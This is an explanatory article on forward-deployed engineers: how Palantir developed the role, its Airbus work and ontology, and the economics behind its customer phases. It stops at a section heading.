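# Palantir's forward-deployed engineers and the AI unit Amazon Web Services launched in 2026

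## What is a forward-deployed engineer?

A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is a software engineer who is employed by a vendor but works inside a customer's organisation, writing code that the customer runs. Palantir, an American company that sells data software to governments and businesses, developed the role in the 2000s, when its main customers were intelligence and defence agencies. The term "forward-deployed" comes from the military, where it describes troops who live close to where they may have to fight. In 2025 and 2026 the job spread through the AI industry. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, cites labour-market data showing that FDE postings between January and August 2026 were more than 1,000% higher than in the same months of 2025, while technology postings overall grew 13%.

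The job exists because some software does not work when it arrives. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) lists the usual reasons: the data sits in old systems, each company works in its own way, and security rules keep outside tools from connecting. Someone has to write the code that fits the product to these conditions. The customer can use its own staff or hire a consultancy, or the company that made the product can provide forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) to do it.

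### An insurer's claims agent

An insurer might, for example, want an AI agent to handle motor claims. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and other programs to carry out a task in several steps. The insurer's agent would read the driver's account of the accident, look up the policy, ask for any missing photographs, propose a payment and pass doubtful cases to a person.

In the pilot, a small trial with nothing at stake, the vendor runs the agent on 200 old claims from a tidy folder, and it gets most of them right. The stakes are higher in production, when the system does real work for the business. Here that means live claims, real money and a regulator who may ask why a driver got nothing.

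On the way there, the insurer discovers that its policies are in one old system, its claims are in another, and a third system came with a company it bought years ago. The customer numbers do not match. Nobody knows whether the agent may open the medical reports that a human claims handler may open, or who has the authority to decide. The manual requires an assessor for every claim above a certain sum, but the handlers have long approved windscreen repairs from a few trusted garages without one, and they keep the list of garages in a spreadsheet. An engineer who relied on the manual would build an agent that handles these claims incorrectly.

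Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026) treats this as normal in large companies, where decades of business logic is held in spreadsheets, exception handling and the heads of long-serving staff, and no agent can read it. Schmidt (2025) makes a related point in *Trading Margin for Moat* about start-ups backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). When these start-ups try to replace a company's core processes with software only loosely connected to its older systems, their agents too often break or fail.

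An FDE would first sit with the claims handlers until she found the spreadsheet. She might then persuade the head of claims to start with only windscreen claims, because they are common and a mistake on one costs little. She would write the code that matches customer records across the three systems. She would get the security team to agree to give the agent an account with fewer permissions than a handler has, and turn the list of garages into a rule that the agent can consult and a manager can change. For some weeks the agent would work on live claims alongside the staff while she compared its decisions with theirs. The insurer would let it make payments only after this trial.

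The companies that sell this work describe similar steps. In a typical engagement, according to OpenAI (2026), engineers first diagnose where AI would create the most value, then choose a few workflows with the customer's management, and then design, build, test and deploy the systems from inside the organisation. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices, where engineers sit down with clinicians and IT staff and build tools for the documentation, coding and insurance approvals that take up hours of a clinician's day. Anthropic's engineers are meant to fit their tools into the workflows staff already use, whereas OpenAI wants to rethink workflows from the ground up. Both texts announced new companies, so they describe plans rather than completed work.

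A good part of the work is not programming. Bensinger, reporting for Reuters, defines the role as including both writing production code and navigating internal politics. Palantir tells applicants in its job advert that they will own a project from the first conversation with the customer to shipping the product, and will deal with everyone from daily users to executives. It also tells them to expect to travel 25–50% of the time, so engineers who work "inside" a customer may not have a permanent desk there.

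### How the job differs from its neighbours

A consultant might interview the same claims handlers, find the same spreadsheet and write a report recommending what to do about it. But consulting firms often build custom systems too, as Everest Group's *Palantir* notes. Amazon, which competes with these firms, therefore oversimplifies when it contrasts its own engineers with consulting that "assesses, recommends, and treats each deployment as a standalone project". The clearer difference is in what they sell. A consultant sells time and expertise and then moves on to the next client, while the FDE's employer sells a product that it wants the insurer to keep using for years.

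The sales engineer works earlier, before the insurer signs. He demonstrates the agent on sample claims, answers technical questions, and usually carries a quota, a target for the sales he helps to close. *Forward Deployed Engineer Interview* (2026), an interview guide on a University of Kentucky careers page, distinguishes the jobs in a similar way. Sales engineers write no production code. Solutions architects, who design how a product would fit a customer's systems, write at most a proof of concept. FDEs arrive after the sale, write code that runs in the customer's environment, and have no quota. But Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, found that many start-ups also use FDEs to win customers. When a buyer doubts that it can make the product work, the sales team offers an engineer to do it.

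A support engineer responds to complaints. If the agent crashes on a scanned invoice, the insurer files a ticket and support finds the bug. But if the agent sends every windscreen claim to an assessor because nobody told it about the trusted garages, the product is working as designed and support has nothing to repair. The two jobs still share a history. In *The Dirty Secret of Forward Deployed Engineering*, Meurer (2026) traces the FDE's work back to keeping customers' installations running, and says it grew into responsibility for what the customer gets out of them.

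The product engineer at the vendor's headquarters may never hear of the insurer. In Palantir's internal shorthand, which Rijo quotes, the product engineer has "one capability, many customers" and the FDE has "one customer, many capabilities". A product engineer can justify spending a month on a tool for matching customer records if a hundred customers need it, whereas the FDE needs it for one customer within days.

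An FDE's work for a customer is also supposed to help improve the core product. If the record-matching code is useful elsewhere, product engineers can build a general version into the product, so the next FDE has less to build. Orosz makes this part of the definition, saying that an FDE alternates between the customer's teams and the teams that build the core product.

People in the field disagree about whether this is a new job. On Palantir's community forum, a user named Denis asked in *Who are Palantir FDEs?* whether the title was just a brand name for solution engineers and implementation consultants. A Palantir FDE of 14 years replied that it was no "thin relabeling of existing enterprise software roles", but a way of developing software in which the company is responsible for the customer's outcome and builds what it learns back into its platforms. The next person to post still considered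 the FDE a rebranded consultant. According to Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, McKinsey concedes that the line between FDE and consultant is blurry, and one of its leaders says that the roles are merging. McKinsey has an interest in the question because it sells consulting and has invested in OpenAI's deployment company.

The sceptics are probably right about many employers but wrong about Palantir. Andrusko (2026) writes in *The Palantirization of everything* that start-ups that try to copy Palantir often end up with pre-sales engineers under a new title. The job title is therefore weak evidence of what a person does. Better evidence is whether the engineer's code runs in production at the customer, and whether any of it reaches the vendor's product.

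### Who sells what, and how they charge

The insurer's agent needs an AI model and computers to run on. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains models and sells access to them. A cloud provider rents out computing, storage and software from its own data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest cloud provider by revenue. Google is both a model provider and a cloud provider.

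Cloud and AI model providers earn much of their income from usage revenue, which rises with the amount of computing or the number of model calls a customer uses. An agent that handles 200,000 claims a year makes about a thousand times as many calls as it did in a pilot on 200 claims, and the bill grows roughly in proportion. A customer that never gets past the pilot stage therefore brings in very little revenue for either kind of provider.

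Systems integrators, such as Accenture and Capgemini, are firms that combine products from several vendors into one working system. An independent integrator or consultancy that sells and delivers work on a vendor's technology is that vendor's partner. Anthropic says integrators lead this work for the world's largest companies.

Consultancies and integrators have traditionally billed by the hour. If the three old systems take twice as long to connect as expected, the insurer pays for the extra time. Under a fixed price, the supplier pays for it. If payment depends on results, the supplier also bears the risk that the agent works but claims are settled no faster. According to Forrester, projects under the traditional hourly arrangement end when the system goes live, and the customer has to find out whether anything improved.

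AWS advertises the newer kind. Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) describes the unit's charges as fixed prices based on outcomes. This description conflates fixed pricing with outcome-based pricing, since a supplier can collect a fixed price whether or not the customer's business gains.

### Why software companies avoided this work

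Copying software costs almost nothing, so once a company has paid its programmers, most of the money from each further sale is profit. The usual measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product. Andrusko, who writes for a16z, says software founders tend to promise investors 80% or more. In an older post, the firm put AI companies at 50–60%, against 60–80% or more for comparable subscription software, and attributed the difference to heavy computing bills and the continuing need for human support. The firm called its evidence anecdotal, and the numbers predate the present generation of products, but the need for human support is the cause relevant to forward-deployed engineers.

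Engineers' time can't be copied from one customer to the next the way software can. In data reported by Fore, the median advertised salary is above $188,000 for FDEs and about $145,000 for other software engineers. If the insurer pays $1 million a year for software that costs the vendor $200,000 to run, the gross margin is 80%. If the vendor also sends five FDEs for six months, their salaries alone come to about $470,000, and the margin drops to 33%. Serving a second insurer would cost as much again, unless code from the first job shortened the second. To serve ten insurers at once, the vendor would have to find fifty engineers.

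According to Everest Group, software vendors sold licences and updates and left implementation to customers or partners, while consulting firms sold their staff's time. The vendors had higher margins than the consulting firms.

Besides paying salaries, a vendor that writes special code for every customer has to keep all of it working each time the product changes. Andrusko calls this the services trap. He says a company that copies the practice of embedding engineers without building on a common platform ends up with thousands of one-off systems that nobody can maintain or upgrade. He also doubts that most problems justify months of engineering on site. He argues that this can make sense for counterterrorism or fraud detection, but not for a mid-sized firm that wants its sales process to run 8% better.

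A low-margin business isn't necessarily a bad one, as Andrusko also grants. A third of a $10 million contract is more money than four fifths of a $1 million one. The economics depend on whether the engineers' share of the cost shrinks as a customer matures. If the insurer needs five FDEs in the first year and none in the third, the vendor has in effect spent heavily to win a software customer, but if the insurer needs five every year, the vendor is running a consultancy. Neely thinks the need for FDEs may well prove temporary in AI, but warns buyers not to pay as though it already had.

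### From Palantir to AWS

Shyam Sankar, now Palantir's chief technology officer, says he coined the term in 2007, though Rijo notes that others date the title to about 2011. For years Palantir was largely alone in the practice. On May 4, 2026, Anthropic and investors including Blackstone announced a services company built around embedded engineers. OpenAI launched its Deployment Company on May 11. On June 30, AWS committed $1 billion to its own Forward Deployed Engineering organisation (AWS FDE), becoming the first cloud giant to copy Palantir's approach, according to The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers' offices* (2026).

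This sequence raises two questions. How much of Palantir's practice carried over to Amazon Web Services, whose main business is renting out computers? And why did companies that sell computing and AI models put billions of dollars into forward-deployed engineering within two months in 2026, after watching Palantir do it for well over a decade?

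## How did Palantir's embedded engineers work?

Palantir's founders wanted to sell software to people whose work they knew almost nothing about. In 2004 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, proposed adapting its fraud-detection methods to counterterrorism and selling the resulting software to the US government. Stephen Cohen, another Palantir founder, was the first to work on it full time. In *The Path to Palantir* (2013), a talk at Stanford, he recalls having about eight weeks to build a prototype for In-Q-Tel, the venture capital fund of the US intelligence agencies. The prototype was mostly screens with little working software behind them, but In-Q-Tel's president liked it and began introducing the company to people in government.

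Palantir showed intelligence analysts demonstrations and learned from their reactions. A start-up would normally interview its future users at this point, but Buteau's *Lessons from Bob McGrew*, a digest of talks by an early Palantir leader who later became OpenAI's chief research officer, notes that ordinary interviews did not work with analysts. Cohen flew to Washington every other week with the prototype. He asked people what they wanted, but says he learned more from watching what they looked at and used. Then he went home, changed the software and came back. One government sponsor began introducing him as "Mr. Two Weeks" because he could build whatever they asked for in that time.

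Palantir's engineers could design a product by flying in with a prototype, but classified data stays on the agencies' own networks, so they had to bring the software there to run it on real data. Vinoo Ganesh, a former Palantir engineer, describes in *The Definitive Guide to Forward Deployed Engineering* the hours he spent in rooms secured for classified work, connecting data across several networks.

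The data was also in worse shape than the founders had expected. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, Sankar says they designed the original product for customers who had already brought their data together. Every customer claimed to have done so, but the data was "a complete mess". Each agency also needed something slightly different. Palantir therefore built a platform that it could adapt to each site, which meant someone had to be there to adapt it.

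### Who created the role, and when

Most accounts credit Sankar, who joined in 2006 as the company's thirteenth employee. Palantir's chief architect, Akshay Krishnaswamy, calls him the original forward-deployed engineer in TBPN Digest's *Palantir's chief architect Akshay Krishnaswamy on forward-deployed engineering* (2025). Accounts date the name to either 2007 or 2011, and both could be right if a few people did the work for some years before the title spread. Hollands's *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (2026) says that Palantir gave the title to its solutions and integration engineers in 2011, and that such engineers ranked low at most software companies. Andrusko dates the model to the early 2010s. All these accounts date from long after the events. Engineers in defence and heavy industry had worked this way for decades without the name, according to stroupaloop's *Everyone is hiring forward-deployed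 engineers, but where are those skills actually built* (2026).

More importantly, Sankar changed what Palantir wanted from these engineers. At first the company saw on-site work as an unavoidable service, according to Summify's *The FDE Playbook for AI Startups with Bob McGrew* (2025), a summary of a talk McGrew gave to the start-up investor Y Combinator. Sankar realized that an engineer who solved a customer's problem on site also learned what the product lacked. From then on, Palantir used its field engineers to decide what to build next.

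### Deltas and Echoes

In the insurer example, one engineer found the handlers' spreadsheet, won over the head of claims and wrote the code, but Palantir divided this work between two roles. The FDE, or Delta, wrote the code, while the deployment strategist, or Echo, talked to the users, worked out which problem was worth solving and managed the customer relationship. Hollands traces the name Delta to Delta Force, the US Army's special-operations unit.

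In his talk, which the investment firm Compound has excerpted, McGrew described the people Palantir wanted for each job. A good Echo came from the customer's field and was "a rebel or a heretic", someone who knew how the work was done and thought it inadequate. A good Delta wrote code very fast and put up with a lot of discomfort. Perfectionists did badly as Deltas because the first version of a tool only had to be good enough to show whether the idea worked.

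The division between the two roles was looser in practice than their names suggest. Nabeel Qureshi, who worked at Palantir from 2015 to 2023, says in *Nabeel S. Qureshi*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast, that the division did not exist originally and that both groups had the title of forward-deployed engineer. Both sat a technical interview. The less technical candidates had to show they could reason about data, but did not need to know the details of an algorithm. Palantir added them because it needed people who could explain the work to an executive and read the mood of a meeting.

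Qureshi writes in his essay *Reflections on Palantir* that a customer team usually had four or five people. They had desks in the customer's building and worked there three or four days a week. At the US National Institutes of Health, Qureshi had a staff badge.

### From the first day to the next problem

Before a team could build anything, it had to get access to the data, which could take longer than everything else. Some customers bought a pilot of 8 to 12 weeks, and the engineers spent nearly all of it getting access, then rushed in the last week to have something to show. Qureshi gives two reasons: security staff locked the data down because that was the easiest way to prevent leaks, and other people benefited from remaining gatekeepers. An employee's job is very secure, for example, if no one else knows how the company calculates its sales figures and everyone has to wait for that employee's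 help.

Palantir could address the worry about leaks through its software, which restricted who could see which rows of a table and recorded who had looked at what. Getting gatekeepers to cooperate took negotiation, and sometimes an order from their superiors.

The team also had to find out whether the customer had described the right problem. In *How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Kepler*, Ganesh (2026) describes a shipping company whose vice-president of operations had requested a dashboard with 14 metrics in a 47-page document. The supplier's team spent four months settling the scope. Then an engineer who happened to be nearby visited the site and asked what the vice-president would do first with the dashboard on a Monday morning. The vice-president would check for late trucks and call dispatch. An automatic message about late trucks was enough, and the team solved the problem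 in four hours. Ganesh has also run field engineering at other companies and does not say that this happened at Palantir, but the example shows why Palantir wanted its engineers at customers' sites.

Once they had the data and a problem, the engineers revised their work daily in response to users. In a typical week, as Qureshi describes it, the team held meetings on Monday and built something that night. On Tuesday it showed the result to a user, and that night it fixed what the user disliked. It did the same on Wednesday, and completed four or five versions a week. Customers were used to contractors who took years, so they noticed when a group of people in their twenties produced something usable within a week or two.

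After a few months the team presented its progress to the customer's leadership. If that went well, Palantir rolled the tool out across the organisation, and the engineers looked for a more valuable problem. By then they knew the company well enough to spot problems that nobody had thought to bring to a software supplier.

Palantir could solve a customer's second problem faster than the first because it could reuse the data it had already connected. Ted Mabrey, Palantir's head of global commercial business, gave Stratechery the example of a manufacturer with too much stock. To address that, Palantir has to connect several of the manufacturer's systems, and the same data then helps with pricing, production planning and shortages at suppliers. Mabrey said the first application typically took six to eight weeks to reach production, and agreed that later ones could take days.

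### An aircraft factory in Toulouse

Qureshi's first real customer was Airbus. Its chief executive had told Palantir that his biggest problem was building a new airliner, the A350, fast enough. Qureshi moved to Toulouse for a year or more and worked in the factory four days a week. Airbus makes the A350's sections in several European countries and assembles them in Toulouse, so some weeks he flew from plant to plant to find out where things were.

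In the factory, the plane moves through a series of numbered stations. Workers at each station have a list of jobs, and each job needs particular parts. Jobs they do not finish move with the plane to the next station. The team at station 31 therefore has to know what the team at station 30 left undone, which parts those jobs need and where in the factory the parts are. When Qureshi arrived, people found this out largely by walking across the floor and asking.

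The information was in SAP, the business software Airbus used to track work and parts. To find a part number, a worker would have needed to know that it was in a table with a name like "S3" or "F1_Z".

Palantir's engineers copied these tables, joined them and translated them into the factory's vocabulary of aircraft, stations, work orders and parts. A worker could then look up aircraft 79, see that it was at station 31 and get a list of the remaining jobs, with the location of each part. Staff could tick off finished work, see what other teams were doing and search old quality defects to see how colleagues had dealt with similar ones. Qureshi describes the result as "Asana, but for building planes", after a popular program for tracking tasks. He admits that these features are fairly basic. The hard part was learning how the factory worked and making sense of its data.

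How much difference the software made is uncertain. Qureshi says it helped Airbus quadruple the pace of A350 production, while Mabrey, describing 2017, spoke of a 33% ramp-up. The figures may cover different periods, and neither man says how many planes Airbus would have built without Palantir. A factory building a new aircraft tends to speed up anyway as its workers gain experience. Qureshi, who owned Palantir shares when he wrote his essay, says that Airbus did the work and Palantir only helped. He recalls, though, that the chief executive called that help critical.

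According to Meurer, Airbus later had thousands of its own engineers building on Palantir's platform, in a programme called Skywise. That is better evidence that the company found the software useful.

### Gravel roads and paved roads

An FDE's job was to solve the customer's problem "and to hell with generalizability", in Qureshi's words. Palantir did not expect a tool that tracks A350s between stations to be useful to a hospital. Product engineers at headquarters were responsible for making the FDEs' solutions useful elsewhere.

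McGrew compares the FDE's work to a gravel road, laid as quickly as possible to take one customer to one place. The product team then has to build a paved highway that many customers can use. It can't just copy a feature from one customer's site, because that feature tends to fit only that customer.

To try to avoid this, McGrew says, FDEs who had built something promising for one customer brought it to the product team in Palo Alto, and together they looked for a more general version. They picked other customers who might want it and invited the FDEs from those sites to help with the design. The finished feature had to work for all of these customers. Product managers ran this process, and Palantir rarely gave that job to anyone who had not first done well as an FDE.

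Palantir first built much of Foundry, the platform it sells mainly to companies, to spare FDEs tedious work. (Its older platform, Gotham, is for intelligence and defence.) Engineers at site after site had to pull data out of SAP and similar systems by hand, so the product team built Magritte to automate this. Contour lets people make charts by pointing and clicking, and Workshop lets them build simple web applications. FDEs at an energy company needed live readings from oil wells, and Palantir added support for streaming data to the platform.

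At first only Palantir's own engineers used these tools. Then Sankar ordered every team to have a customer using them within about three months. Qureshi remembers this as horrible, because the tools crashed constantly and were designed for programmers. But the complaints forced the product team to make the tools reliable, and after three or four years of this work the company had Foundry. Sankar dates the turning point to 2017, when Palantir moved its commercial customers onto Foundry.

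FDEs' work changed as the product improved. Their early job, which Meurer dates to about 2008, was to keep installations running, and it could mean coming in at two in the morning because someone had unplugged the machine. By about 2012 the platform was stable enough that the scattered data became the main problem. By 2016 FDEs were building applications on the data, and around 2020 they were teaching customers to build their own. They kept the old duties as they took on new ones, so two people with the same title could have had quite different jobs.

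### The ontology

The Airbus team turned SAP's tables into representations of aircraft and work orders, and this was the most important step that Palantir generalised. Palantir calls the result an ontology, a shared model of the things a customer deals with, how they relate to each other and what people can do to them. The ontology sits on top of the raw data.

Companies need such a model partly because their departments use different words for the same thing. At one logistics company, Ganesh found that sales staff said "customer", operations said "client", finance said "billing entity" and the developers said "org ID". The company's systems could not match these terms, so errors arose whenever data passed from one department to another. Similar labels can cause the opposite mistake, where different things are treated as the same. If one system has a "customer_id" and another an "account_id",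 someone who knows the business has to decide whether they identify the same customer, which was one reason to have an engineer on site.

In the Airbus case, an aircraft would be an object in the ontology. Its current station would be one of its properties, and links would connect it to its work orders. Marking a work order as finished would be an action, and the ontology can also hold rules about who may do this. A hospital can describe its nurses, wards and shifts in the same way, and TBPN Digest mentions nurse scheduling at the Cleveland Clinic as an example. The product engineers therefore had to build only the general tools for defining objects and connecting them to data. The FDEs at each site used those tools to define the customer's own objects and connect them to its data.

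Qureshi says Foundry's ontology came directly out of the Airbus work, but the basic idea is probably older. He lists "ontology" among the company's old words, and shivanathd's *The Difference Between a Forward Deployed Engineer and a Consultant*, drawing on McGrew, describes a scheme that could represent a person, a ship or a money transfer, which would matter more to an intelligence analyst than to a manufacturer. Palantir may have learned from the Airbus work how to apply an idea from intelligence to industry.

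The ontology made the FDE's work faster but not unnecessary. *Forward Deployed Engineering 101* (Bai, 2026) points out that a business manager can look at organised data and still ask what it is for. Bai, who worked at Palantir and is now at Anthropic, says that a company like Google has engineers who could build applications that use the data, whereas an oil company may not. Palantir therefore sent its own people to build them.

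### Conflict between the field and headquarters

Palantir's product engineers and field staff did not get on well. According to Ganesh, the product engineers thought the field staff lacked technical rigour, and the field staff thought the product engineers lacked urgency. Both had a point, because FDEs took shortcuts that someone later had to clean up, and engineers at headquarters built things for customers they had never met.

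Ganesh saw the second problem in 2013. His team had built a system called Phoenix to store financial transactions, but nobody on the team had ever seen the data it was supposed to hold. Phoenix filed transactions in ten-minute blocks so that it could easily delete old records a block at a time. This worked well until a customer's data arrived with an empty date field. The software read the blank as January 1, 1970, a common default in computing, and tried to create a block for every ten minutes since then. That came to 2.3 million blocks, and Ganesh recalls that the system would have needed 14 terabytes of memory just to start.

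Palantir responded with Project Frontline, which Ganesh helped lead from about 2015. New software engineers spent around six months in the field before starting their product work. More than 250 people went through it, or about 350 by his more recent count. But some engineers got stuck in the field for a year, and the regular FDEs did not always welcome them. Many spent their months deploying software they would never work on again. Palantir then began matching each placement to the engineer's later job, so someone who was going to build monitoring tools first went to a customer where monitoring was a problem.

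The conflict between FDEs and product engineers never went away completely, because they answer to different people. An FDE has one customer with an urgent need, while the product engineer who could help may have 350 customers. Compound quotes a Palantir insider who considers the company the best in the world at managing this conflict but still says "we suck at it, because it's so hard".

### What insiders say it took

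Krishnaswamy says the essential feature of the model is that work in the field determines what the company builds, though outsiders often mistake it for a superior kind of sales engineering. FDEs were expected to spend their evenings talking to the product teams and to show the customer a new version two days later. Qureshi likewise thinks the most radical thing about Palantir was that an FDE could build an entirely new product if the problem required one. At many other companies, he says, people with the same title can only fit the existing product to the customer.

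Along with this freedom, Palantir had unusually little hierarchy. Apart from the chief executive and five or six directors, nearly everyone had the same title, and Qureshi writes that nobody could tell anyone else what to do. Colleagues told admiring stories about an engineer who had ignored a director and built something that turned out to be essential.

Such a company depends heavily on whom it hires. For a long time a founder interviewed every candidate before Palantir made an offer, and Qureshi spent one of his interviews talking about the philosopher Wittgenstein. The company recruited former soldiers and intelligence officers when few technology firms wanted them. It also sent new employees *Impro*, a book on improvised theatre, because the book explains how people signal status to each other. An FDE who could not judge social situations was unlikely to get the data. Palantir still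 presents the hardship as an attraction. Meline von Brentano, its head of digital transformation strategy, wrote in August 2026 that sending engineers to remote places had helped it win talent from much richer companies, as Fore reports.

Palantir also had to tolerate a good deal of waste. Qureshi compares the company to a Petri dish, in which clever people built "little fiefdoms" and went off in random directions. With many small teams working independently, some were bound to duplicate each other's work. Others left behind code that nobody had meant to keep. Ganesh once wrote a quick, temporary script to delete a customer's old data. A year later it was running in several places inside an organisation of almost 100,000 people, and his team had to support it for years. He now advises engineers to assume that anything they ship will run for 18 months.

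McGrew thinks the customer's top management matters most. In his experience, a project that doesn't address one of the chief executive's five most important problems will probably fail, because the organisation won't have the energy to finish it. If the IT department refuses to let the software in, someone senior has to overrule it. The engineers' usual contact, a manager a few levels down, may also prefer them to work on something easy, and a team that agrees can please that manager for months without doing much for the business. At Airbus, the chief executive had chosen the problem himself.

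Even under these conditions, McGrew does not recommend the method to everyone. Palantir embedded engineers because each customer needed something different, and he tells founders who can sell the same product to every customer to do that instead.

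## What did the practice cost Palantir, and when did it pay?

Palantir reported its first annual profit for 2023, twenty years after its founding. Between 2008 and the end of 2019 it earned $3.4 billion in revenue, and by then its accumulated deficit, roughly the running total of its losses, had reached $3.8 billion. Outsiders first saw these earlier accounts in full in August 2020, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2020) that Palantir filed with the US financial regulator before listing its shares. In it, Palantir argued that it loses money on a new customer while its engineers work on site, but makes money on that customer later. The figures mostly support this, but the measure Palantir chose leaves out some large costs.

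### Acquire, Expand and Scale

Palantir sorts its customers into three phases at the end of each calendar year:

- **Acquire:** the customer brought in less than $100,000 that year, typically because it was trying the software in a short pilot that Palantir ran free or nearly free.
- **Expand:** the customer brought in more than $100,000 but cost more than it paid.
- **Scale:** the customer brought in more than $100,000 and paid more than it cost.

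To decide whether a customer covers its costs, Palantir uses contribution margin:

contribution margin = (revenue − cost of revenue − sales and marketing costs) ÷ revenue

Contribution is the dollar amount left after subtracting cost of revenue and sales and marketing from revenue, with stock-based pay excluded from both costs. Cost of revenue is mainly the pay of people who run and support the software for paying customers, plus the cost of hosting it. Sales and marketing includes the people who carry out pilots and look for new uses at existing customers. One FDE may do all of this, so Palantir assigns these costs to each account according to how many people worked on it and for how long, as it explains in its annual report for 2020 (*Form 10-K*).

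"Sales and marketing" is a misleading name for much of this spending. Salespeople were only about 3% of Palantir's staff at the end of 2020, or some 70 people, yet the company spent $285 million on sales and marketing that year, excluding stock compensation. Most of the money must have gone elsewhere, including to engineers working on pilots.

The two filings give results for 2019 and then for the same customers through 2020. The dollar contributions below for Expand and Scale are calculated from Palantir's rounded margins.

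| Phase at end of 2019 | Revenue, 2019 | Contribution, 2019 | Revenue from the same customers, 2020 | Contribution, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquire | $0.6m | −$65.4m | $77.1m | $13.2m |
| Expand | $176.3m | −$76m (−43%) | $360.4m | $169m (47%) |
| Scale | $565.7m | $311m (55%) | $613.4m | $429m (70%) |

The 2019 contributions add up to about $170 million, but Palantir reports $157.2 million, or 21% of revenue, for the whole company. Rounding explains only part of the difference.

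Despite this positive contribution, Palantir made a net loss of $579.6 million in 2019. Contribution excludes research and development ($238 million that year), general administration ($254 million) and stock-based pay ($242 million). The research costs include the pay of the product engineers who turned FDEs' one-off solutions into general features. That pay is part of what the practice cost, because without those engineers Palantir would have fallen into the services trap that Andrusko describes.

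Palantir puts a customer in the Scale phase only if it is profitable, so the 2020 columns are better evidence than that group's profits. Customers that had been in the Expand phase doubled their spending and went from a large loss to a 47% margin. The Acquire customers still lost Palantir $13.9 million in the first half of 2020 and became profitable as a group only in the second half. These totals account for customers that left, because a customer that stopped paying added nothing to its group's revenue.

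The group totals don't show the large differences between customers. A quarter of the Acquire customers brought in 65% of that group's revenue in the first half of 2020. Palantir concedes that not every new customer becomes a long-term partner.

### One customer over three years

A simplified example shows why the order of costs and income matters. Suppose Palantir takes on the insurer with the motor claims, and an engineer costs $300,000 a year, including travel and overheads. The numbers are invented, but the margins in the second and third years are close to Palantir's 2019 averages.

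| Year | Phase | Insurer pays | Engineers | Cost of engineers | Hosting and other costs | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Acquire | nothing | 5, for four months | $0.5m | none | −$0.5m |
| 2 | Expand | $1.2m | 5 | $1.5m | $0.2m | −$0.5m |
| 3 | Scale | $3.0m | 3 | $0.9m | $0.4m | $1.7m |

After two years Palantir has lost $1 million on the insurer. In the third year the insurer pays more because it uses the software in more departments, and it needs fewer Palantir engineers because its own staff do some of the building. By the end of that year Palantir has made a net $0.7 million over the three years.

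If Palantir runs three such pilots and all three customers stay, it makes $2.1 million. If one customer leaves after the pilot, the other two together earn Palantir $2.4 million in years two and three, but it has still spent $1.5 million on the three pilots, so its profit falls by more than half, to $0.9 million. If the third customer instead leaves at the end of the second year, after the engineers have spent a full year building for it, only $0.4 million remains.

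The result improves greatly if customers stay, because each additional year like the third adds $1.7 million per customer. Palantir's twenty largest customers in 2019 had been with it for 6.6 years on average and supplied 67% of its revenue. But most of its contracts let the customer leave at any time. Rapid growth also makes the accounts look worse for a while, because Palantir loses money on every new customer at first. It warns investors about this, and about the risk that months of work on a free pilot may lead to little or no revenue.

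### Software company or consultancy?

When Palantir's shares began trading in September 2020, their value depended heavily on whether investors saw it as a software company. According to Quartz, listed companies that sold software by subscription were worth about 16 times their past year's revenue on average, and were generally profitable and growing by at least 50% a year. Palantir had grown by about 20% a year over the previous five years and had never made a profit. Investors still valued it at $21 billion on its second day of trading, about 20 times the revenue it expected for 2020.

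Quartz doubted that Palantir could add customers as cheaply as those companies, because its platforms seemed to need a lot of customization and engineering support. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that Palantir was "clearly not an enterprise software company" and that its finances looked more like a government contractor's. InvestorPlace's *Investors Should Let the Palantir Dust Settle Before Choosing a Side* quotes another analyst on the worry that Palantir was "consulting-like", with limited potential for long-term margins.

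In *Palantir Shows Its Cards*, the statistician Roger Peng (2020) noted that Palantir's gross margin was 67% in 2019, which he thought was typical of a software company. But it spent $450 million on sales and marketing, almost as much as its gross profit of $500 million. Peng guessed that much of this "selling" was consulting work to understand the customer's problem, learn how its data was organised and fit the software to both. Little of that work carries over to the next customer. He concluded that Palantir could become profitable only if these costs fell a lot.

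Palantir had already answered this criticism in its filing, saying that "some companies throw people at the problem" whereas it built platforms. It said that installing the software and starting work with a customer took an average of 14 days in the second quarter of 2020, less than a fifth of the time a year earlier, and six hours in some cases. It also said customers could connect their main business systems and start building applications in as few as 4 days, down from as many as 45.

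The second comparison is weak because it sets the fastest case in 2020 against the slowest in 2019. The first is more convincing, but it doesn't fully answer Peng, because a customer can have the software running in two weeks and still need months of an engineer's time to find out what to do with it.

Palantir's full-year results for 2020 supported its case better. Revenue rose 47%, while the number of full-time employees rose only 2%, from 2,391 to 2,439. A firm that sells its staff's hours could hardly have grown that much with so few extra employees. Contribution margin rose from 21% to 54%.

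Some of this improvement came because engineers stopped flying to customers during the pandemic. Palantir reports saving about $72 million on travel and other staff costs, which accounts for roughly 7 of the 33 percentage points. In early 2021 the NZ Herald questioned whether the jump in sales and margins would last. It also noted that revenue had grown 77% from governments in 2020 but only 22% from companies, although Palantir wanted investors to see it as a supplier to business.

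Palantir's contribution margin also excluded stock pay, though engineers paid partly in shares still cost shareholders something. Euromoney's *Corporate finance* mocked the measure as a way to get investors to ignore a company's other running costs. With stock pay included, the margin was about 7% in 2019 and 5% in 2020, so the improvement disappears. The 2020 figure is too low, because the listing forced Palantir to record $769.5 million of stock pay at once, much of it for work in earlier years. The 2019 figure is too high for the same reason. The margins for these two years therefore can't establish how much the engineers cost.

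Morningstar's *Peering into Palantir's Data Market Disruption* predicted that cheaper installation would raise Palantir's adjusted operating margin from −45% in 2019 to the mid-to-high 20s by 2025. This margin counts research and administrative costs but not stock pay. Even this optimistic forecast was too low. In August 2026, Palantir forecast adjusted operating income of about $1.29 billion on revenue of $2.16 billion for the next quarter, a margin of about 60% (Fortune, 2026).

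### How the work became cheaper

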